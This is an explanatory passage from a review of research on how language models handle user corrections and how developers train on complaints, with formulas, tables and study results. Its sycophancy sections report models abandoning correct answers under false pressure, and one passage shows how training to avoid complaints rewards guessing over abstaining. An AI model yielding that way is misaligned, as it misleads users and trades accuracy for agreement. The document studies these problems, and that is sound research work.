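Asking repeatedly had fixed only two of the 81 errors by the fifth turn, and starting a new conversation fixed none. When the user gave the model the option to abstain, it abstained on 94% of the questions behind these errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly twice.

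Documents helped mainly when they contained the answer. In four models, a retrieved sentence with the answer fixed 67–76% of persistent errors, while a sentence without it fixed at most 12%.

None of this proves that the model lacked the facts, because Tran didn't test whether it had stored them. Most of the messages also asked for brief answers, which leave little room for thinking, and Calderon and colleagues found that models can recall some stored facts only after thinking.

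### Room to reconsider

Telling a model it is wrong without explaining why can work better when the model has more room to reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and replied to every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With a reply limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B fixed 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

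Whether challenging every answer helps depends on the model's initial accuracy $a$, the share $c$ of wrong answers it corrects and the share $k$ of right answers it abandons. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

This is positive only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even accuracy is $0.432/(0.432+0.136)$, or 76%, and its initial accuracy was lower, at 66%. The same rule explains the damage in Tran's experiment, where $c$ was 15% and $k$ was 60%. At those rates, the bare complaint would have helped only a model with an initial accuracy below 20%.

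Multiple choice makes correction easier because ruling out one option leaves only three. A model that replaced every wrong answer with a random alternative would fix a third of them. Qwen3-4B fixed more than that while keeping most of its right answers, so it wasn't just picking another option at random.

However, some of the improvement could come from reasoning about the question for the first time, rather than from the user's complaint. The models gave their first answers without any reasoning, and Lee reports no comparison with a neutral request to think again. Lee tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters.

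### Finding errors in longer answers

Knowing where the error is matters more for a program or a long explanation than for a date. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied this by planting errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. The original answers came from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash made four corrupted versions of each, with one error per version:

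- *reversed causality*, such as claiming that higher interest rates caused inflation when inflation had caused the higher rates
- *a crucial omission*, such as deleting the condition that limits a database command to inactive users, so that it removes everyone
- *a swapped entity*, such as naming the wrong programming library
- *reversed logic*, such as allowing an installation only if the user is not an administrator

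Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three short complaints about each error, one explaining the fix, one describing the problem and one saying only that the answer was wrong. Two models then revised the corrupted answers, with and without the feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the explanation of the fix to judge whether each revision had made it.

The researchers ran a similar test on 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations. They excluded personal preferences, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and later saying that it should be vegan. The table shows the share of errors that each model repaired:

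| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

(The paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, but the figures above match the averages of its detailed results.)

Even without feedback, the models were told to improve the answer, so Gemini's 86.3% shows how many errors it could find when asked to revise. Tran's result was very different, as asking again fixed nothing. This is probably partly because a model can often detect a planted error by checking the answer's logic or comparing it with the surrounding text, which isn't possible with a single date. The planted errors also didn't come from gaps in the revising model's own knowledge.

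The figures for real conversations are much less certain. Human checks of the repairs agreed well with the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, but the kappa was only 0.24 on real conversations. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Many real users also don't say what the right answer is, so the judge can check only whether a revision responds to the complaint, not whether it is correct.

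Vaguer feedback helped less. Qwen3-8B repaired 59.5% of planted errors when told only that the answer was wrong, 65.9% when told what the problem was and 80.8% when told how to fix it. For Gemini 3 Flash, detailed results on about 100 examples of each error show that a bare complaint didn't always help:

| Planted error | No feedback | "Wrong" only | Problem described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed causality | 84.8% | 79.6% | 91.1% |
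| Crucial omission | 84.0% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Swapped entity | 75.0% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| Reversed logic | 83.3% | 89.4% | 93.5% |

The drop for reversed causality is about five answers in a hundred, so it could be due to chance, or the bare complaint may have led the model to change something else. Describing the problem improved the results for all four kinds of error.

### Judges that miss the correction

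Earlier research had found user feedback less useful, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this is largely because of how researchers compared the answers. Researchers often show a language model two answers and ask which is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of the planted errors, made with and without feedback. It preferred the revision made without feedback in 38% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27%, and called the rest ties.

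Sometimes both revisions had fixed the error, so either preference could be reasonable. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the error and the other hadn't. The judge should always have preferred the repaired answer, but often it didn't:

| Revising model | Planted errors | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
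| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 54% |

The judge preferred the original answers to the corrupted ones at least 96% of the time, but the error was almost the only difference between them. The revisions differed in many other ways. When the model revised without feedback, a larger share of its changes were to style, which may have distracted the judge from the remaining error.

Models also seem to have trouble judging corrections that they couldn't have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time for errors Gemini could fix without help, but 72.2% of the time for errors Gemini could fix only with feedback. A developer who uses a judge like this to select feedback for training could discard real corrections.

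The result for real conversations is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the researchers used the automated repair check to decide which answer should win, and human checks often disagreed with it. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in that check. The planted errors are better evidence because agreement with humans was much higher.

### When the user is wrong

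A model that accepts every correction will also accept false ones. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, models changed an average of 46% of their answers after a user asked whether they were sure, across ten models and seven tasks. Researchers call agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*. One suspected cause is training on human ratings, which can reward agreement.

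Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" They also measured how often it fixed a wrong answer after receiving a note with evidence for the right one. The table averages the results over four datasets:

| Model | Right answers lost to a false suggestion | Wrong answers fixed by evidence | Fixed when the user presented the evidence as an opinion |
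|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen was much less likely than the Llama models to give up a right answer, but only slightly less likely to accept good evidence. So a model can resist false suggestions and still accept some corrections.

The way a user phrases a complaint also affects how readily a model agrees. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The more aggressive ones led to more agreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models object less to false statements attributed to a textbook than to similar ones attributed to a friend. Trusting a textbook more is often sensible, but a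 user can cite one without having read it.

Newer and larger models can still give in when a user disagrees. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that in all 21 screening attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it, but it switched to "wrong" when the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion. This is a single example about a moral judgment, so it doesn't show how often the model abandons correct facts.

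### Telling learning from yielding

Some changed answers are corrections, so counting changes isn't enough to measure sycophancy. SycEval, a test from 2025, challenges answers to mathematics and medical questions with four increasingly strong rebuttals, ending with an invented citation. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval's overall sycophancy rate includes changes from wrong to right, even when the challenge was valid. SycEval also reports these changes separately from changes from right to wrong, and the separate figures are more informative than the total.

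A better test compares how a model responds to true and false corrections. When the user in Tran's study said the model was wrong and supplied an answer, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the right answer on 80% of the questions it had got wrong, but gave up 25% of its right answers when the correction was false. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, distinguished true corrections from false ones better, accepting about 83% of the true ones and giving up only about 6% of its right answers.

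When a model can't answer a question itself, it may be able to tell a correct correction from a mistaken one only by the evidence the user provides. A source the model can read is useful evidence. Repeating the claim more forcefully adds little, so a model that changes its answer for that reason is giving in to the user without learning anything.

A bare complaint can also be evidence, depending on when users make it. Suppose users complain about 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and a model is 80% confident in its answer. After a complaint, the odds that the answer is right should fall to

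$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.05}{0.40} = 0.5$$

or a probability of one third. If the user wants answers only above 75% confidence, the model should now look for a better answer or abstain. In Tran's and Lee's tests, by contrast, every answer received the same challenge whether it was right or wrong, so the challenge said nothing about which answers to change. Training a model to ignore all such challenges could improve its score on these tests while making it worse at using real complaints.

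Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to keep right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 abandoned fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of errors that evidence could fix also fell, by 49 to 54 points. Training models both to keep right answers and to fix errors when given evidence worked better, though it failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

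The trade-off can be avoided. On questions about less popular entities, the combined training made Llama 3.1 47 points less likely to yield and 14 to 20 points more likely to accept evidence. But all the evidence in these tests supported the right answer, so the results don't show whether the models could recognise a false or unreliable source.

Yielding and accepting evidence seem to share parts of the network. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding were also among the 50 most involved in accepting evidence. Lee's results suggest that this overlap may matter less when a model can reason. With short replies, a classifier trained to predict which wrong answers a model would correct could also help predict which right answers it would abandon, but it no longer helped with long replies.

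### Failed attempts left in the conversation

After a user complains, the wrong answer usually stays in the conversation, where the model might copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this effect in small agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. The agents received error messages from the software (*execution feedback*) rather than complaints from users.

The experiment measured the probability of a faulty call before the agent had tried it, and again once the call and its error message were in the transcript. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If agents had taken the most likely token at every step, none would have made that exact call before the failure, but they would have made it in 19% of cases afterwards.

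To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that only acknowledged the call. The model still became much more likely to repeat the faulty call, and the call's presence in the text accounted for 83% of the effect. So the main problem was copying rather than a failure to understand the error message.

Gumaan then let a 500-million-parameter Qwen model attempt 24 tasks with different ways of recording its failures:

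| Treatment of a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also instruct the model not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Replace the call with a description of the error | 16% | 33% |
| Prevent the model from generating the same call | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed attempt made repetition worse because it restored the exact text that had led to the faulty call, and an agent that always picks the most likely token will make the same call again from the same text. Telling the model not to repeat a call had no clear effect on repetition, although the model solved more tasks. Preventing repetition directly didn't help it solve any more, so avoiding an old error wasn't enough to find the right call.

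These results may not apply to ordinary chatbots, because the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and the effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. Gumaan didn't test whether it disappears in much larger ones. Still, a user who repeats the question in a new conversation after a wrong answer faces a similar problem. In Tran's experiment, doing this fixed none of the 81 errors. Adding a source or describing the earlier mistake gives the model new information.

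## What a model learns from negative feedback in training

A thumbs-down has no effect on a model's weights until a developer trains on it. The change then affects every user's conversations, not just the one that got the thumbs-down.

The simplest way to use a complaint is to make the rejected answer less likely. If $y$ is the answer and $x$ the question, one training step changes the weights by

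$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training on negative feedback is a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) step with the sign reversed. It lowers the probability of every token in the answer, so if a biography's only error is a birthday, the correct name and university also become less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a score for spotting harmful tokens before the update. A more basic limitation is that the step doesn't specify what the model should answer instead.

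### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.60, a second wrong answer with 0.20, the right answer with 0.10, "I don't know" with 0.05 and everything else combined with 0.05. If training removed the first answer and rescaled the others, the second wrong answer would rise to 0.50, the right one to 0.25, "I don't know" to 0.125 and everything else combined to 0.125. The model would still be wrong at least half the time, and its most likely answer would be the second wrong one.

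Gradient steps can give a worse result. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable score, penalising one answer raises the score of every other answer $i$ by $\eta\,\pi_i$. The ratio between two of the others then changes by

$$\Delta \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \eta\,(\pi_i - \pi_j)$$

so the likelier one pulls further ahead. The last column below shows the result of five such steps with $\eta = 1$, counting "everything else" as a single answer:

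| Answer | Before | Removed and rescaled | After five penalty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong answer | 60% | 0% | 1% |
| Second wrong answer | 20% | 50% | 83% |
| Right answer | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| "I don't know" | 5% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Everything else | 5% | 12.5% | 3% |

The penalty has almost eliminated the first error, but the right answer is no more likely than before and "I don't know" is less likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove for a simple classifier that penalizing one answer always makes the most likely of the other answers more likely, and that much of the freed probability goes to that answer.

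The effect is strongest when the penalised answer was already unlikely. If a user complains about an answer from the "everything else" row, one step of the same size raises the probability of the first wrong answer from 60% to 72% and lowers that of the right one from 10% to 7%. A developer could easily cause this by training a new model on complaints about an older one, because the new model may rarely give the answers that users complained about. Complaints about the current model's own answers carry less of this risk.

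A real model doesn't have a separate score for each answer. The same weights produce all its answers, and those answers consist of many tokens, so the numbers above only illustrate the direction of the effect.

### Preference pairs

A developer can add a positive target by training on pairs of answers. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) needs two answers to the same question, with a label for which is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a replacement for RL from human feedback that needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

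$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before this training, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

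The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall even when the right answer becomes less likely. In the example above, let the right answer be $y^+$ and the first wrong answer $y^-$, with $\beta = 1$. The loss starts at $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If training halves the right answer's probability to 0.05 and cuts the wrong one's to 0.06, the gap is $\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.1 = \ln 5$ and the loss falls to 0.18. The pair's total probability has fallen from 0.70 to 0.11, and the other 0.59 has gone to answers outside the pair, possibly including the second wrong answer.

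*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews several analyses in which DPO often lowered the probability of the preferred answer along with the rejected one. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 questions with fixed pairs of answers. Over eight passes, the preferred answers, the rejected ones and rewordings of both all became less likely. Meanwhile, the average log-probability of the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each step rose from −113 to −63.

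To weaken the effect, they first ran SFT on both answers in each pair, so that the rejected answer was no longer unlikely when DPO began. This version lost slightly to the ordinary one before DPO. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. For factual errors, though, this remedy would require first training the model on the false answer.

The penalty may still be useful. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to an unregulated penalty on answers that are already easy to reject, rather than to preference training in general. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests the penalty may be one reason DPO generalises better than SFT. In its experiments, the penalty affected the model's behaviour mainly on inputs outside the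 training distribution, and only later in training.

DPO trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, but a thumbs-down identifies only the worse one, so the developer has to find the better one. Drawing another answer from the same model is risky. In the example, the model's next different answer has a 50% chance of being the other wrong one, and DPO would then train the model to prefer one error to another.

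### Single labels

*Kahneman-Tversky optimization* (KTO) needs only one answer and a label of good or bad, which is exactly what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In the form given by *Step-KTO* (2025), the method first measures how far training has moved an answer, and how far it has moved the model as a whole:

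$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big)$$

The second quantity is the reference point. The loss for one labelled answer is then

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if the label is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

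The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer weight good and bad labels differently. If $\beta$ and $\lambda_U$ are 1 and $z_0$ is zero, cutting the probability of the first wrong answer from 0.60 to 0.06 lowers its loss from 0.5 to 0.09. The push to lower it further is then only a third as strong as at the start, which limits how far the penalty goes. But the loss doesn't specify which answers should receive the 0.54 of probability that was removed.

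In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed DPO, even though Ethayarajh and colleagues had split each preference pair into two separately labelled examples. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. That is useful because real feedback is mostly negative, but it doesn't show that KTO would work with negative feedback alone. The tests covered mathematics and general answer quality, and the results don't show how often the models hallucinated.

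### Replacing the wrong answer

When a user explains what was wrong with an answer, a developer can have a model rewrite the answer and then use the new version for supervised fine-tuning. The training example should normally contain only the original question and the corrected answer. If it also includes the wrong answer and the complaint, the model learns to fix its answer after a complaint rather than to answer correctly the first time.

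A rewritten answer gives the model a target to learn from, which a penalty does not, but the rewrite has to be true. If the user wrote only "that's wrong", the model doing the rewriting may have no better information than the model that made the error. If the user supplied a fact, that fact still has to be checked.

Users' corrections, even when true, are likely to include many facts that the model doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on such facts could increase hallucination once the model had learned them. A large set of verified corrections could therefore fix the model's answers to the questions it contains but make answers to other questions worse. The KL penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used could limit this damage.

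The remaining option is to relabel the question with "I don't know". In the example, one SFT step towards that answer, again with $\eta = 1$, raises its probability from 5% to 17% and lowers that of the first wrong answer from 60% to 43%. By contrast, the penalty alone made abstention less likely in the end. However, a model may have stored the right answer but failed to recall it, and training it to abstain could then hide knowledge that better retrieval would have found.

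The methods ask for different things from the user:

| Method | What the developer needs | What replaces the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A complaint | Mostly whatever the model already favours |
| DPO | A better answer to the same question | Ideally the better answer |
| KTO | A good or bad label | Nothing specific, unless good labels cover the same question |
| Rewriting | A complaint with usable content, or a source | The rewritten answer |
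| Abstention label | A complaint and a test of what the model knows | "I don't know" |

A sensible rule would be to choose the training target after a user complains. The developer could verify the error, then sample several answers to see whether the model ever gives the right one. If it does, training can make that answer more likely. If it doesn't, abstention is the safer target, unless the fact is important enough to teach with safeguards against interference.

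### Finding feedback in ordinary conversations

Developers were trying to learn from users before current chatbots existed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes how Hancock and colleagues trained chatbots in 2019 using replies that showed the conversation partner's attitude. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues used ratings and written comments from deployed dialogue systems in 2023.

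Few users rate every answer, so Liu and colleagues looked for feedback in what users wrote next. They used two collections of real conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. Besides praise, the researchers counted four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information.

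The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback automatically. On the labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it flagged only 36% of all the messages that contained feedback. A training set built this way therefore includes many messages without feedback and misses most of the messages with it.

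Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The researchers read through them and found that users tended to praise models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about equally common whether users praised the answer, complained or did neither, so they didn't explain the complaints.

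### Training on users' complaints

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints improve training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 requests, and two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, trained on them. For some runs, GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint. For others, it saw only the request. A control used requests chosen at random, which shows how much of the improvement comes from copying a stronger model. These are the results with WildChat data:

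| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good and bad labels, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

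Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, using the complaints improved Mistral's score much less than using random requests did, and it lowered Vicuna's score. With LMSYS data, using complaints scored higher than the random control on MT-Bench only for Vicuna, and scored lower than the control on WildBench for both models.

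One explanation from the paper is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. Many complaints reveal something the user hadn't said, such as a wish for more detail. A model trained on the improved answers may learn to guess at unstated wishes and follow instructions less closely. GPT-4 scored both tests, and model judges can miss real corrections, so part of the difference between the two results might come from the scoring. But an explanation based on scoring would also have to account for why the same judge favoured the complaint-based answers on MT-Bench.

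### Using the complaint token by token

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing a new answer. Their method, SDPO, runs the same model twice over the answer that the user complained about, once as normal and once with the user's next message in the prompt. If the $i$-th token has probability $p_i$ in the first run and $q_i$ in the second, its advantage is

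$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If a token's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.15 once the model sees the complaint, the token's advantage is $\ln 0.25$, or about −1.4, and training makes it less likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no", but the model adds an explanation after "yes". When the user objects, the method can penalise the explanation without penalising the "yes", which isn't possible with a thumbs-down on the whole answer. If the next message is unrelated, such as a multiplication problem, the advantages are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from it.

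Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for containing feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones:

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
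| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

When the conversations contain feedback, the improvements are small but appear on every test. Ordinary SFT on the logged answers did much worse, cutting the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. This is unsurprising, since older models had written many of those answers and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

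SDPO can only teach a model to do what it already does when it sees the complaint. That works when the model overlooked an instruction, but it is riskier for facts, because a bare complaint made the model in Tran's study give up its right answers far more often than it fixed its wrong ones. If a model reacts like this, SDPO would train the reaction into the weights, and the model would lose confidence in right answers even when nobody complains. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't by itself separate honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

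### Selecting what to learn

A single message can contain a correction, a personal preference and a new request. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, therefore split each message into parts before training. Their system, SLIFT, sorts the parts into three groups:

- *Fix*, for something every valid answer to the original request needs, such as a factual correction or a length limit that the model ignored
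- *Spec*, for an optional refinement, such as an analogy about kitchens
- *Null*, for anything that gives no reliable direction, such as an unrelated request for a poem

One LoRA adapter learns to apply the fixes by default, using a version of SDPO with a KL penalty that keeps the model's other behaviour close to the original. A second LoRA adapter checks whether each finished answer needs an optional refinement. If it does, the first adapter revises the answer.

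The main test, MemoryBench, uses another language model to play the user. These are average scores on new tasks:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| SFT | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| SDPO | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, fixes only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT, complete | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Unlike the other methods, the complete system can revise its answer before the user sees it, so the "fixes only" row is the fairer comparison with SDPO. That row is still 2 to 3 points higher than SDPO. This supports the idea of choosing what to learn from each message, although the added KL penalty may also have helped.

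The model also needed to learn when to leave an answer alone. When the researchers trained Ministral's second addition only on cases that needed refinement, its IFEval score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, probably because it kept changing answers that already followed the instructions.

Real users were harder to learn from than simulated ones. In an automated assessment, 97.0% of the simulated feedback was relevant, specific and usable, but only 50.4% of the real feedback was. The gap remained when the researchers matched the kinds of task. In the real data, Qwen3-8B classed only 19% of the parts as fixes and 38% as giving no reliable direction. After training on real feedback, Ministral gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but its MMLU-Pro score stayed about the same. Results with simulated users therefore probably overstate what a developer would gain from real complaints.

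SLIFT's sorting also has a weakness when corrections are factual. The model being trained judges whether a correction is a fix, even when it lacks the fact needed to check it.

Users' behaviour can reveal problems that they don't mention. Li, Ge and colleagues had 24 people carry out tasks on 200 websites written by two coding models. The participants wrote 341 complaints, and a model identified 585 problems from recordings of their sessions. A coding agent repaired the sites, and the researchers fine-tuned the coding models on the original coding steps, edited to lead directly to the repaired versions. Human judges gave the highest ratings to the models trained on problems found in the recordings, although inspecting the code alone had produced about five times as many criticisms. Watching users would help less with hallucinations, because people run into some of a website's faults when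 they try to use it, but their behaviour usually won't show that a birthday in a model's answer is false.

### Whether one correction spreads

*Knowledge editing* means changing one fact in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. Suppose a developer corrects Kalai's birthday. The model should then give the new date however the question is worded, and should correctly answer questions that depend on it, such as whether his birthday is in autumn. It should also still get other computer scientists' birthdays right. Training on one question and answer directly enforces only the new answer to that exact wording.

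Ren and Sutherland found that during SFT, rewordings of a preferred answer became slightly more likely at first, then less likely as training continued, even though they had never been wrong. During DPO, rewordings of a rejected answer lost probability more slowly than the rejected answer. Penalising one false sentence may therefore not stop a model from making the same claim in other words. However, most of the answers were conversational, and the experiments tracked only the probabilities of answers, not what the models had learned about particular facts.

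They also found that SFT on an answer to one question made the model more likely to give the same answer to other questions in the training set. A correction about one person could therefore cause a hallucination about another. Kaplan and colleagues measured interference between similar names, which is a related risk because corrections to hallucinations usually concern real people and places.

A correction could do a different amount of damage than the training in Kaplan's experiment, because it has to replace an answer the model already gives, whereas the experiment added facts about invented places. To test a correction, a developer would need to start from the model's actual errors and, before and after training, ask reworded questions, questions about what follows from the correction, and questions about similar entities. Including some of these questions in the training data would help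 with rewordings and consequences, and known facts about similar entities could serve as replay.

### Effects on accuracy and abstention

Higher scores after training on complaints don't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations. MT-Bench and WildBench rate overall answer quality, so Liu and colleagues' results on them don't show how accurate the models are or how often they abstain. MMLU-Pro is more relevant because it tests knowledge, and SDPO and SLIFT left scores on it almost unchanged. But the score counts only correct answers, so it can't show whether a model has replaced wrong answers with "I don't know". To find out, researchers would have to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same factual questions before and after training on real complaints.

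Complaints could easily make abstention rarer. Suppose users complain about a share $c_w$ of wrong answers, $c_r$ of right answers and $c_a$ of abstentions, and training minimises the number of complaints. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ then does better by answering than by abstaining if

$$p > \frac{c_w - c_a}{c_w - c_r}$$

provided that users complain more about wrong answers than right ones. Users therefore set a confidence threshold like the one Kalai and colleagues proposed, without meaning to. If they complain about 40% of wrong answers, 5% of right ones and 10% of abstentions, the threshold is 86%. If they complain about 30% of abstentions, it falls to 29%.

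Users often can't tell that an obscure fact is wrong. If they complain about only 20% of wrong answers but about 30% of abstentions, a model trained to avoid complaints does better by guessing than by abstaining, however unlikely its guess is to be right. The incentive to guess would then be strongest on the rare facts where models are least reliable. A developer can avoid this by using complaints to find questions worth checking, then basing the reward on whether the answer was true and whether the model could have known it.

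## What happens when a model keeps learning from its users

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that models usually don't learn from their use after release. Some companies now repeatedly collect user feedback, train the model on it and release the updated version, in one case several times a day. Errors can build up over these cycles because each update changes the answers that users react to next.

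### Fewer reports where errors are more common

The number of error reports a developer can expect about a topic each day is

$$\text{reports} = \text{queries} \times \text{topic share} \times \text{error rate} \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{noticed})$$

Suppose a model answers 10 million queries a day, and users notice 20% of its errors and report 1% of those they notice. All the numbers in this example are invented:

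| | Common topic | Rare topic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of queries | 1% | one in a million |
| Queries a day | 100,000 | 10 |
| Error rate | 5% | 50% |
| Errors a day | 5,000 | 5 |
| Reports | 10 a day | 1 in 100 days |

The model is ten times as likely to be wrong on the rare topic, but the developer gets only a thousandth as many reports about it. Collecting 50 reports would take five days for the common topic and almost 14 years for the rare one. The real gap is probably wider, because users are less likely to notice an error about an obscure subject. If they noticed only 2% of errors on the rare topic, the developer would get one report every 1,000 days.

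Together, though, a hundred thousand topics as rare as this one would make up 10% of queries and produce 1,000 reports a day. That is far too few per topic to correct individual facts, but it might be enough to teach the model to abstain more often on unfamiliar questions in general.

Real reactions are also scarce and uneven. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave a "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. These reactions clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. At that rate, a topic with ten queries a day would get about one reaction every 100 days. Users may complain at a different rate, but a developer who relies on reactions like these will learn little about rare factual questions.

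### Ratings in deployed chatbots

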